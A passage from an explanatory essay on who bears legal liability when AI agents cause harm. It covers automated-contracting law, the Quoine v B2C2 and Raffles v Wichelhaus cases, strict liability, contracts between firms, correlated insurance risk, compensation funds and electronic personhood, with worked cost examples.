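Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. The UN's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties agreed otherwise. Countries can add an exception that stops the other party from relying on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or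 should have known that the user didn't expect it.

In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal decided *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over trades made by software. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake that B2C2 had exploited. Because programs have no knowledge of their own, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the software. It found that he hadn't written it expecting to exploit such a mistake, and held Quoine liable for cancelling the trades.

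That approach works for fixed rules written in advance, but less well for a language model, which can produce an offer that none of its developers considered. If courts looked only at the developers' state of mind, they would almost never find that an agent had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake.

The misunderstanding over "approved" that led a repairer's agent to buy tiles resembles an older English case, *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864). A buyer and a seller agreed on cotton from a ship called *Peerless*, but there were two ships of that name and each side meant a different one, so the buyer didn't have to accept the cotton. If both meanings of "approved" were equally reasonable, a court could likewise find that the insurer had ordered nothing. The repairer would then bear the cost of the tiles because it had already paid for them, even though it was no more at fault than the insurer.

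None of this lets a company blame its agent for acting independently. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 explicitly bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and point to other people's fault, so two companies can still blame each other.

### Strict liability and the €800 photo

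One proposal is to make deploying organisations strictly liable, so that they pay for harm their agents cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. People who were harmed wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. The case for holding the deploying organisation liable is that it chose to use the agent, profits from it, and is easier to find than a developer on another continent. The European Parliament recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI in 2020.

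The main objection is that this can leave a careful company paying for harm that another could have prevented more cheaply. Splitting the bill may also give neither company enough reason to prevent the harm. Suppose the two companies face a 5% chance each year of a €24,000 accident like this one, an average loss of €1,200 a year. Either could prevent it by requiring a photo of the covered roof, at a cost of €800 a year. This would save €400 a year overall, but if each company expects to pay half of any damage, it would save only €600 by spending €800, so neither requires the photo.

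Making one company pay the full €1,200 would solve this if that company is the one that can act. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider. When a status is misunderstood, that party might be the platform rather than either company, because the platform could define the word once for everybody.

### Letting the companies decide

The companies could also settle it by contract. They might each put €400 towards the photo, or agree that whoever postpones a repair bears the risk. They know more about their work than a legislature does and can change the terms when they change their agents. This is probably the easiest improvement for companies on a shared platform to make.

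But a contract binds only those who sign it, and the homeowner didn't. Even if they had, under the Product Liability Directive a company can't use a contract to escape its liability to an injured person. A large insurer could also make every small repairer accept all the losses, including those that only the insurer could prevent. And in the open tier there may be no contract before the harm happens.

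### Insurance and pooled funds

Compulsory insurance would ensure there is money to pay the homeowner, as it does for victims of car accidents. An insurer can also demand better controls or a certificate before it covers an agent. However, insuring agents is difficult because many share a model and may fail together.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a €24,000 loss. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or €2.4 million, and will rarely see more than 130. If they all use the same model and a single fault triggers every loss at once, the insurer sees no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 claims in the other, totalling €240 million. The average annual loss is the same, but an insurer with €5 million in reserve could pay the claims in the first case and not in the second. An insurer facing the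 second risk might exclude AI from its policies or charge more than small companies can afford.

A compensation fund can cover cases where nobody can find the company behind an agent. In the UK, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured or untraced drivers, using a levy on motor insurers. A similar fund for agents could pay victims in the open tier without first settling which of the many parties involved was responsible.

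Such a fund would, however, weaken the incentive to be careful. If 1,000 companies pay equal shares and one of them spends €1,000 to prevent €10,000 of expected harm, its own contribution falls by only €10 on average. Charging more to companies whose agents do more damage would fix this, but the fund would then have to work out whose agents did the damage. A reasonable compromise would be to pay victims first and investigate only the larger losses.

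### Making the agent a legal person

The most radical idea is to let an agent own money, sign contracts and be sued, as a company can. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". The appeal is that the homeowner could sue a single defendant, the repairer's agent, without having to work out how its developer, provider and deploying organisation had divided their duties.

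More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the following year. The strongest objection is that an owner could keep the profits and leave the agent with nothing. If a court ordered an agent with €50 in its account to pay the homeowner €24,000, the homeowner would get only €50. The owner could then shut the agent down and start an identical one the same day.

A law could require every agent to hold, say, €100,000 or carry insurance. The homeowner's protection would then come from the money, which legislators could instead require from the deploying organisation without creating a new kind of legal person. Personhood also wouldn't settle who was at fault, because a court would still have to decide which of the two agents, instead of which of the two companies, should have known what "secured" meant.
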